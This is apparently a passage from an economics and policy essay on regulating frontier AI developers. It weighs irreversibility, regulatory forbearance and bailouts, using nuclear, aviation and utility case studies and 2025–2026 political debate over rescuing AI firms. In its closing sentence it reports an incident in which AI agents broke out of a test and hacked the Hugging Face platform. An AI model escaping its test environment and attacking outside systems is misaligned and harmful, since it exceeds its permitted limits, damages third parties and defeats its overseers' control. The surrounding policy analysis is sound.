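People have an extra reason to wait when a mistake can't be repaired. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. If people preserve it this year, they can still build on it next year, but if they build on it and later learn how valuable it was, they can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn more gives preservation an additional value, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

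Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Once other people have copies, nobody can recall them. There is an 80 percent chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it is worth $10 billion to society, and a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous and will do $30 billion of harm. On average, publishing now is worth $2 billion (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so publishing looks like a good idea.

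Suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. Society would then have an 80 percent chance of getting $9 billion and would otherwise lose nothing, for an average of $7.2 billion. A regulator that allows immediate publication gives up $5.2 billion of expected value, even though immediate publication is worthwhile on average.

The case for waiting depends on learning something. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value", and says that this value requires an opportunity to learn more. If the tests in the example revealed nothing, waiting would reduce the value of publication from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. But a test that never rejected a safe model would be worth the delay if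 it caught a dangerous one more than about 13 percent of the time.

Waiting is also less attractive if the developer can reverse the release. If it kept the weights on its own computers and could withdraw the model after only $1 billion of harm, releasing the model immediately would be worth $7.8 billion on average, more than waiting for a perfect test.

Many releases are partial, for example when a developer first gives a model to a few hundred customers. *Information and the concept of option value*, a later analysis of Arrow and Fisher's idea, found that some standard conclusions need to be modified when people can choose how much to develop. A regulator may do better to limit a release than to ban it.

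Halting a model can also cause irreversible harm. If the model would have sped up the discovery of a cancer drug, some patients will die during the delay. A developer that loses its lead may also never regain it. The argument for waiting thus supports whichever choice is easier to undo, which will usually be a temporary halt if the model might cause a catastrophe.

### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some sectors can't switch back.

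A sector should switch once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains now from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. It depends on the chance μ that the technology is harmful, the rate λ at which a disaster would arrive if it is, the chance η that the sector couldn't switch back, and the damage δ. The growth rates g_N and g_O and the discount rate ρ determine how much future losses count.

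As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that it is harmful and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, and that the technology would do damage worth one to five times what those sectors produce with it.

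If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, the best policy takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption in this model because a more capable technology also does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, the best policy is to adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

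Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. An expected bailout would reduce that share and lead them to adopt even sooner. A government could correct this by taxing the technology's use before any disaster, or by banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. If the regulator didn't enforce the ban, companies would again adopt too early in those sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly set aside taxes after a disaster, partly because governments might not impose them.

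All this supports acting before harm occurs, but the figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. Both technologies start out equally good in that example, so part of the delay comes from waiting for the new one to become better than the old one. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, and its disasters are milder than the worst ones people fear from AI, because the economy survives and keeps growing. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

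### Can regulators see the danger in time?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, pointed out that if harm shows up only when people use AI, slowing adoption also slows learning, and faster adoption may be better.

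Gans's model has two periods. Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 26 percent chance of also causing damage of 4. The expected damage is 1.04, so without a chance to learn, society should avoid it. Now suppose using AI everywhere in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful. If people could then stop using it, they should adopt it everywhere immediately. They would lose 0.04 on average in the first period, in exchange for a 74 percent chance of a benefit of 1 in the second. If they couldn't stop, they should use it in about half of the possible places (counting second-period benefits at 90 percent of their value). The need to learn can therefore be a reason to use more AI even when adoption is irreversible.

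Restraint is open to a serious objection when the harms, such as job losses and misinformation, depend on how millions of people respond. Gans notes that laboratory tests may reveal a technology's direct effects but miss what happens once people change their behaviour. A regulator that held back every model until it was proven safe might never learn how people would respond.

The objection is much weaker for catastrophes. If the first clear sign of danger is an accident that destroys the government, nobody can use the lesson. Gans's paper is mainly about familiar harms, and his model assumes that society survives into the second period and can act on what it has learned. Smaller accidents might give a useful warning first, which would be a reason to start with a limited release. But a laboratory is surely a better place to look for some dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a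 biological weapon.

Regulators also don't have to detect the danger itself if they can threaten to halt a developer's work over skipped tests or poor security. This works only if the required practices make accidents less likely. If the worst danger comes from something that no current test can detect, a developer might follow every rule and still cause a catastrophe, and a strict regulator would do little more to prevent it than a forbearing one.

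### Would developers restrain themselves?

The people who run AI companies would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, so perhaps they need neither liability nor regulation to make them careful.

Suppose, as before, that they would count a disaster as a personal loss of 5,000 only if it was too severe for any rescue, and that such disasters make up three quarters of the risk. They would then accept only a 0.018 percent risk if they expected neither protection. A certain bailout would raise this to 0.019 percent, and certain forbearance to 0.022 percent. Both protections would do little harm, and the difference between them would hardly matter.

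Fear alone probably would not work so well. Trout reviews evidence that people often exaggerate very small probabilities or round them down to zero, and that firms have similar biases. Companies in older industries tend to manage rare disasters better if their industry has already had one. Frontier AI is a young industry, and many of its founders have succeeded by being more optimistic than others.

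Developers may also believe that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. Suppose a developer thinks that whenever its own model would cause a global catastrophe, there is a 90 percent chance that a competitor's model would cause one if the developer held back. Its own carelessness then seems to make only a tenth as much difference to its leaders' lives and the company's value, so even leaders who are terrified of a catastrophe could see little point in trying to prevent one. If the developer expected forbearance, it would accept a 0.16 percent risk of an accident, more than a developer that cared only about its share price would accept.

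The threat of a halt would reduce this risk to 0.061 percent. A halt loses the developer money and time whatever its rivals do, so the threat deters even people who think they can't change the outcome. Fatalism therefore makes forbearance more harmful. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave racing between developers the same average severity as dangerous AI capabilities, the highest of any risk, and a 17 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

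### When a rival takes over the risk

Halting one developer may not prevent a catastrophe if another builds the same thing. Suppose a regulator finds a model with a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would do $10 trillion of harm, and halting it would cost the developer $40 billion. If no one else would release a similar model, the halt prevents $100 billion of expected harm. But if there is a 50 percent chance that a less careful foreign company will release one instead, with a 1.5 percent chance of an accident, the halt reduces the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points. It then prevents $25 billion of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

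Irreversibility makes this problem worse. If a local factory closes because of pollution and its competitor abroad expands, the factory's neighbors at least have cleaner air, but a global catastrophe would hurt them just as much wherever it began.

The regulator's threat could still make the developer at home more careful, since the developer would lose the $40 billion whether or not the danger moved elsewhere. But when the time came, the regulator would have a good reason not to carry out the threat, and a developer that understood this would expect forbearance from the start. An agreement with the foreign company's government to stop similar models would make the threat more believable and more useful.

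## Evidence from nuclear power, aircraft and public utilities

In the model, forbearance does more damage than a bailout when the worst accidents are too large for any state to repair. But the model's numbers are invented, so this section looks at industries where companies had one protection without the other. In the United States, the law caps a nuclear operator's liability to the public, but the regulator can shut its plant. In Japan before 2011, an operator had unlimited liability but little to fear from its regulator.

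### US nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act only covers harm to other people. An operator that wrecks its own reactor still loses the reactor.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, far below the $560 million liability cap, so the cap saved the owner nothing. It may still have made operators less worried beforehand about larger accidents.

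Financial exposure did not lead nuclear operators to police one another before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1975 Congress made every operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with payments due only after the accident. Trout points out that the operators set up no effective body to check each other's safety until after Three Mile Island. They also had liability insurance from a pool of insurers with money at stake, and that didn't prevent the accident either.

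After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and shares good practices among them. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. Trout calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and cites researchers who argue that it depends on a constant threat of stricter government rules.

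US reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the late 1990s than in the early 1980s, and none has melted down since 1979. Meltdowns are so rare that their absence could be luck, but the premiums that insurers charged around 1981 provide a rough check. According to a study that Trout cites, those premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the roughly 100 US reactors would have had about ten more serious accidents by now. Either safety improved a lot or the insurers were too pessimistic, perhaps because they charge extra for uncertain risks. An official estimate from 1975 put the rate at one in 20,000 years, which would make the absence of meltdowns likely even if safety had not improved. However, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

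If safety did improve, the institute may not be the only cause. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and they also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

### Peach Bottom

The history of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows that peer pressure alone could do little. The institute's president, Zack Pate, described it in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984 the institute found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met privately with the top two executives in April 1986. The grade rose one step that autumn but fell back the next year.

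In late 1986 the utility hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They saw operators asleep on duty and told managers. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC. *Information Notice No. 87-21* (NRC, 1987) records that the agency received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. It had found that control-room staff had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive at times for at least five months, and that supervisors knew or should have known. In the company's own interviews, witnesses described rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

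According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency closed the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation. The NRC did not have to show that anyone had been hurt.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, the NRC also proposed its largest fine ever, along with fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators. The closure must have cost the company far more. If electricity sold for $30 a megawatt-hour, two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each would earn more than $1.25 million in a day, and the NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989. By then, the company said it had changed radically, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

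The institute had more influence once the plant was closed. In his letter, Pate blamed senior management and asked the company to send copies to its directors, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the NRC. The campaign group TMIA (2019) reports that Austin resigned in February 1988 after the criticism became public. Trout credits the institute with forcing out the chief executive and the chief operating officer by sharing warnings that the two executives had ignored.

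The NRC was also slow, and could have acted more firmly months before the engineers came forward. Pate's letter shows that the agency criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report and that its chairman met the chief executive that November.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC was more accommodating in 2001. After cracks turned up at another plant in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the agency asked operators of similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in March 2002. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that the company warned of high costs and possible power shortages. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency agreed to let the plant run until 16 February.

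According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the auditor of the US Congress, the company then found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor's six-inch-thick lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

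Officials disagreed about whether this was forbearance. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company expense. The inspector general also thought that the agency had come to expect absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, a much higher standard than it had applied at Peach Bottom. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of its commissioners. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that there was no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion when it made the decision.

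GAO found that the staff's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. That makes forbearance more likely but doesn't prove it, because the staff may have honestly judged the risk acceptable, which would not be forbearance.

The extra weeks probably did little damage, since the corrosion had built up over several years. A more serious problem was that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected the plant less. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't realise what they meant. An AI regulator that relaxed its checks on a developer with a good reputation could make the same mistake.

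The liability cap applied to both plants, so it can't explain why the NRC closed Peach Bottom within days but gave Davis-Besse extra time. But the evidence also differed, since the NRC had confirmed that operators were sleeping at Peach Bottom and only suspected cracks at Davis-Besse.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's 1961 nuclear liability act was harsher on operators than American law in that it made them pay for all the harm from an accident, without a cap and whether or not they were at fault. However, it required insurance or other security for only a limited amount, ¥120 billion per site by 2011, and allowed the government to help with the rest. Operators might therefore have expected a bailout.

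Before the disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the disaster, Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The inquiry found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators had not made TEPCO fix the problem.

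In 2008 TEPCO's calculations suggested that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, well above the 10-metre ground on which the main reactor buildings stood. TEPCO gave the regulator this figure only four days before a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site. Three reactors then melted down.

The state kept TEPCO in business. It set up a fund to help pay compensation, and TEPCO and other nuclear operators were to repay most of the money over many years. In 2012 it invested ¥1 trillion in TEPCO and took majority control. The shares had lost more than 90% of their value, while the banks and bondholders kept their claims in full. If investors foresaw these terms, lenders had little reason to press for safety, but shareholders had a great deal to lose. Forbearance seems a better explanation for TEPCO's neglect than an expected bailout, because complying with an order to protect the backup power supply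 would have cost little compared with the disaster.

But another plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator and liability law. Its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Each company's own decisions clearly mattered too. The inquiry could not establish what TEPCO would have done under a stricter regulator. It also looked for failings after everyone knew the outcome, which can make a danger seem more obvious than it was.

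The leniency did not last. Trout notes that nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years after the accident. Operators that had counted on forbearance lost far more than they would have spent on sea walls and waterproof generators.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the 737 MAX was unsafe, because airlines and passengers avoid planes that crash. The company still sold it with software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

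The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. Delegation isn't itself forbearance, since the regulator can still act on the results of the company's checks. But it makes the regulator depend on the company for information. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, so the FAA failed to understand the danger rather than choosing to overlook it.

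In December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the FAA did. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion.

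These losses were large enough to matter to any company, but the prospect of them did not prevent the crashes. Weak oversight is one explanation. Boeing was also rushing to match a new plane from its rival Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, so it might have taken some of the same risks under a stricter regulator.

Boeing settled the criminal case in January 2021 by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of about $244 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Two days before the period ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, and it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the government agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case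 that November but disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest.

Boeing is also a major military supplier, and a criminal conviction can put federal contracts at risk. Two months before the 2025 agreement, the US Air Force chose Boeing to build a new fighter. No public evidence shows that Boeing's military work influenced the prosecutors, who cited the uncertainty of a trial. It is therefore unclear whether they showed forbearance or ordinary discretion.

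Boeing may also have had some bailout protection. In 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to companies critical to national security, and many people assumed that most of it was for Boeing. Boeing instead borrowed $25 billion from private investors, after the Federal Reserve had promised to support the corporate debt market. The 2020 support can't explain the faulty software, which Boeing had designed years earlier.

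### Public and private utilities

Statistical studies can compare thousands of workplaces, though they measure everyday rule-breaking rather than disasters. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities under two US environmental laws. Public bodies have something like both expected bailouts and expected forbearance. They rarely close for lack of money, and a regulator may hesitate to punish them because taxpayers or customers would pay the fine.

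For air pollution, the study followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, it covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. The comparisons adjusted for differences between states and years, previous violations, and local incomes and unemployment.

| | Public compared with similar private facilities |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
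| Having high-priority air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more |
| Being fined for air violations | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action over water violations | 3% less likely (could easily be chance) |

The difference in monitoring violations is particularly relevant to AI. These violations usually occur when staff fail to take enough water samples, analyse them properly or report the results. Managers have more control over this work than over the quality of the river their water comes from. A developer that skips safety tests is neglecting a similar duty.

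It isn't clear that leniency caused the extra violations. Public managers often need political approval to raise prices or buy equipment, so obeying the rules may be harder for them. The difference in violations between public and private utilities was largest for water, but the evidence that regulators treated public water utilities more gently is weak. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large sources of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect on violations.

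The study can't separate the effects of the two protections, because public bodies tend to have both. But it suggests that a state takeover of an AI developer could make it harder to regulate. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress. A state-owned AI developer might have similar allies in the legislature.

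### Random safety inspections in California

Many workplace inspections follow an accident or complaint. Injuries often fall after a bad year anyway, so a drop after an inspection doesn't prove that the inspection caused it. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections of workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random from dangerous industries.

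One study compared 409 businesses inspected by a safety agency with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but didn't. It counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors also make companies keep fuller injury records, which can make safety seem to get worse. The inspected businesses had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted at least five years.

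The study found no sign that inspections caused job losses or put companies out of business. The sales estimates were imprecise, however, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 8 percent.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that one inspection saved an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. The estimate is rough because it relies on a survey of executives about the hidden costs of injuries. If it is close, many employers had been losing money by neglecting safety and did not fix the problem until an inspector came. Insurance may be part of the reason, because it paid for some of the losses.

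This study is the strongest evidence in this section that enforcement itself improves safety. But it measured the effect of an inspection on the workplace inspected, and Levine notes that it did not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. Expected leniency affects employers by weakening that threat. The inspectors may also have helped by pointing out hazards that managers hadn't noticed. A frontier AI developer would gain less from such help, because it usually knows more about its models than an inspector does.

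### Restraint or financial loss?

In these cases, safety seems to have depended more on whether a regulator could be expected to restrain a company than on how much money the company could lose. American nuclear operators had capped liability and a regulator that sometimes closed plants, and they avoided another meltdown. TEPCO had unlimited liability but a weak regulator, and Boeing had billions at stake but a regulator that deferred to it. Both companies had major accidents. In California, inspections made workplaces safer even though employers already had financial reasons to prevent injuries.

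The evidence for this pattern is limited. TEPCO may have expected a bailout as well as forbearance, and no US reactor has faced a tsunami like the one that hit Fukushima in 2011. After Three Mile Island, US operators also began paying insurance premiums that depended partly on safety, so their financial incentives changed along with their supervision.

Finances also affect safety. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and closing Peach Bottom was a strong punishment largely because the plant could earn nothing while shut. As in the model, a state that also covered the cost of a halt would remove much of the deterrent.

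The nuclear, aircraft and utility cases are few and hand-picked, and disasters are overrepresented among them. Disasters lead to inquiries, which usually find that the regulator was lax. Nobody investigates a lax regulator when no disaster follows, so lax regulation can look more dangerous than it is. The savings and loan studies are more reliable in this respect because some of them followed thrifts that recovered as well as those that failed.

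Accidents also prompted several of the stricter regimes. American nuclear operators founded their institute because of Three Mile Island, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after Fukushima, and Congress tightened aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. Any later improvement in safety could be due to the new rules, to greater caution after the accident, or to chance, since an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one.

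None of these disasters approached the scale of harm that people fear from AI. Fukushima forced roughly 150,000 people from their homes, but Japan still had a government that could take over TEPCO and courts that could award damages. The case for restraint is strongest for accidents that would leave no government or courts, and no industry has had such an accident.

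## Whether AI developers have reason to expect a bailout

By December 2026, US officials had said several times that they would not bail out AI developers. A developer could still expect one, just as people build on a flood plain expecting the government to protect them even after it has said it won't.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

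On the same day, a podcast came out in which Altman said "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* pointed out that the two remarks together sounded like a request for a promise of rescue. But Altman had recorded the interview almost three weeks earlier and was answering a different question. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman mentioned past financial crises, said the government ends up as the last resort for anything big enough, and added that he didn't want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies.

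Friar soon wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". On 6 November Altman posted that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. "Taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions," he wrote, in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He made an exception for loan guarantees to chip factories in the United States.

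David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI because the country had at least five major developers: "If one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*). A day later, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

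Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. On 27 October OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand US manufacturing, including of the electrical grid parts that data centres need. It also wanted the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip plants to AI servers and data centres. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported that some commentators saw a contradiction. Strictly speaking there may not have been one, since the loan guarantees were for manufacturing and a tax credit isn't a guarantee. Both measures would have made OpenAI's expansion cheaper at public expense without paying its debts if it failed.

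In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 18 November, Warren asked the White House for assurances that it would not use public money to prop up AI companies unduly. Sacks had not replied to her by the end of January.

### More debt and more refusals

OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue in 2025 was $20 billion. Other companies owed much of the debt behind this expansion. Warren cites a November 2025 report that partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI.

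A year later, the sums across the industry were much larger. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, put total investment in AI, of which borrowing is only a part, at nearly $1 trillion for 2026 and the industry's share of the US economy at 3.6 percent. The debt is harder to add up because companies often raise it through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that can obscure who would bear a loss. Schiff lists banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds among the lenders. Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, reported in October that Meta was spending more cash than its business brought in.

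As the debts grew, more people demanded that the government rule out a rescue. In spring 2026, Matthew Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, warned that the boom looked increasingly like a speculative bubble and urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for help. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) reminded Democrats how much the Obama administration suffered for seeming to rescue the bankers behind the 2008 crisis. Schiff's article appeared in November, and Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reported that he would also introduce a resolution against bailing out companies and wealthy investors that had bet on AI.

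In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if they failed financially. It would run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a water or power utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would be in line with the civil service. These harsh terms might reassure some founders, but not shareholders. The government has not adopted the proposal.

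### Why a rescue might come

One reason for AI developers to expect a bailout is that their failure could hurt the stock market. Leicht argued in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written shortly after Friar's remark, that faith in AI had driven much of the recent rise in US share prices, and that a crash would be "political poison" for any president. If OpenAI faltered, investors could lose faith in the other developers too.

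Contracts between the companies would spread the damage. OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and another $300 billion from Oracle. Nvidia had promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI over time, much of which would pay for Nvidia's own chips. If OpenAI collapsed, its suppliers would lose a huge customer, and some would be left with debts they had taken on to serve it. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes Matt Calkins, the head of a software company, as saying that OpenAI was making deals with so many partners "that they won't want OpenAI to fail". Warren suspected that this was deliberate. Her letters don't prove it, but a government would face the same problem if OpenAI collapsed, whether or not OpenAI had planned it.

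AI also matters to the armed forces and to competition with China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, argued that if winning the race against China is existential, public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". Congress helped Lockheed in 1971 because of its military importance. According to Leicht, the carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in politically important states.

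### Why it might not

OpenAI looks more like Lockheed than like the carmakers, because it employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which rarely decides national elections. But if AI companies needed rescuing because they had missed their revenue targets, Leicht expects people to ask whether the technology was really so important, which would weaken the comparison with Lockheed too.

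A failed developer's staff and equipment could also move elsewhere. Albergotti recalls that when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, almost every employee threatened to join Microsoft. Leicht points out that other companies could use the data centres, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. Many of the planned data centres haven't been built, so cancelling them would destroy nothing. This is a good argument against saving a particular developer, but lenders could still lose a lot of money. A pension fund that had lent against a data centre could do so even if a new owner bought the building cheaply and kept it running.

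The industry is also unpopular, and Leicht thinks a bailout could become a liability for a White House that delivered it. He names two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, who were already taking positions against AI, and expects that populists on the left could easily do the same. Friar's remark made things harder for OpenAI by forcing the government to take a public position. Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely, and thinks OpenAI benefits more from seeming too big to fail, which reassures investors and partners, than from any plan for a rescue.

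### Can a promise not to pay be believed?

Sacks and the unnamed officials made their statements when no developer was failing, so refusing help had no consequences for them. Their promise not to help is most believable if one developer fails alone, because the remaining companies could serve its customers, and much less believable in an industry-wide crash, when all five companies might be in trouble at once. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry.

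Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from AI in October 2026, during a worldwide fall in technology shares. That forecast doesn't commit the government to anything if it is wrong. Schiff recalls that the Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve said before 2008 that mortgage losses were contained, then went to Congress for a rescue.

The elections of November 2026 made the refusals somewhat more credible. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and leading members of the party had publicly opposed a bailout. But a resolution like the one Schiff planned would not be binding, and in 2008 members of both parties voted reluctantly for a rescue. The government can also help companies without a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve's support for the corporate debt market in 2020 helped Boeing borrow privately, and similar support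 could help AI companies without anyone calling it an AI bailout.

Schiff wrote that AI companies lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. President Trump also intervened here, restoring Huang to the job, and Nvidia's shares soared. Critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Restoring an executive isn't a bailout unless state money or guarantees come with it, and Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models. Still, investors could reasonably conclude that the president would intervene if AI shares fell.

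Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, apply Block's idea of a covert bailout to a bill the Senate passed in November that would make it easier to build data centres and supply them with power. They concede that the bill doesn't explicitly promise taxpayers' money. It would make building cheaper but wouldn't repay anyone if the builders failed. Their more worrying example is from the summer, when the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules. That makes the debt easier to sell throughout the financial system. If more ordinary savers and institutions hold it when a crash comes, a government will find it harder to keep a promise not to help.

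### A market crash or an accident?

Nearly all of these statements are about investors losing money because demand for AI is lower than expected. Officials have said much less about what would happen to a developer whose model caused a disaster.

Bessent gave the clearest answer in September 2026, after AI researchers publicly warned that the technology might destroy humanity. He said the labs wanted the government to relieve them of liability, and that "we will not do that" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident that summer in which its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

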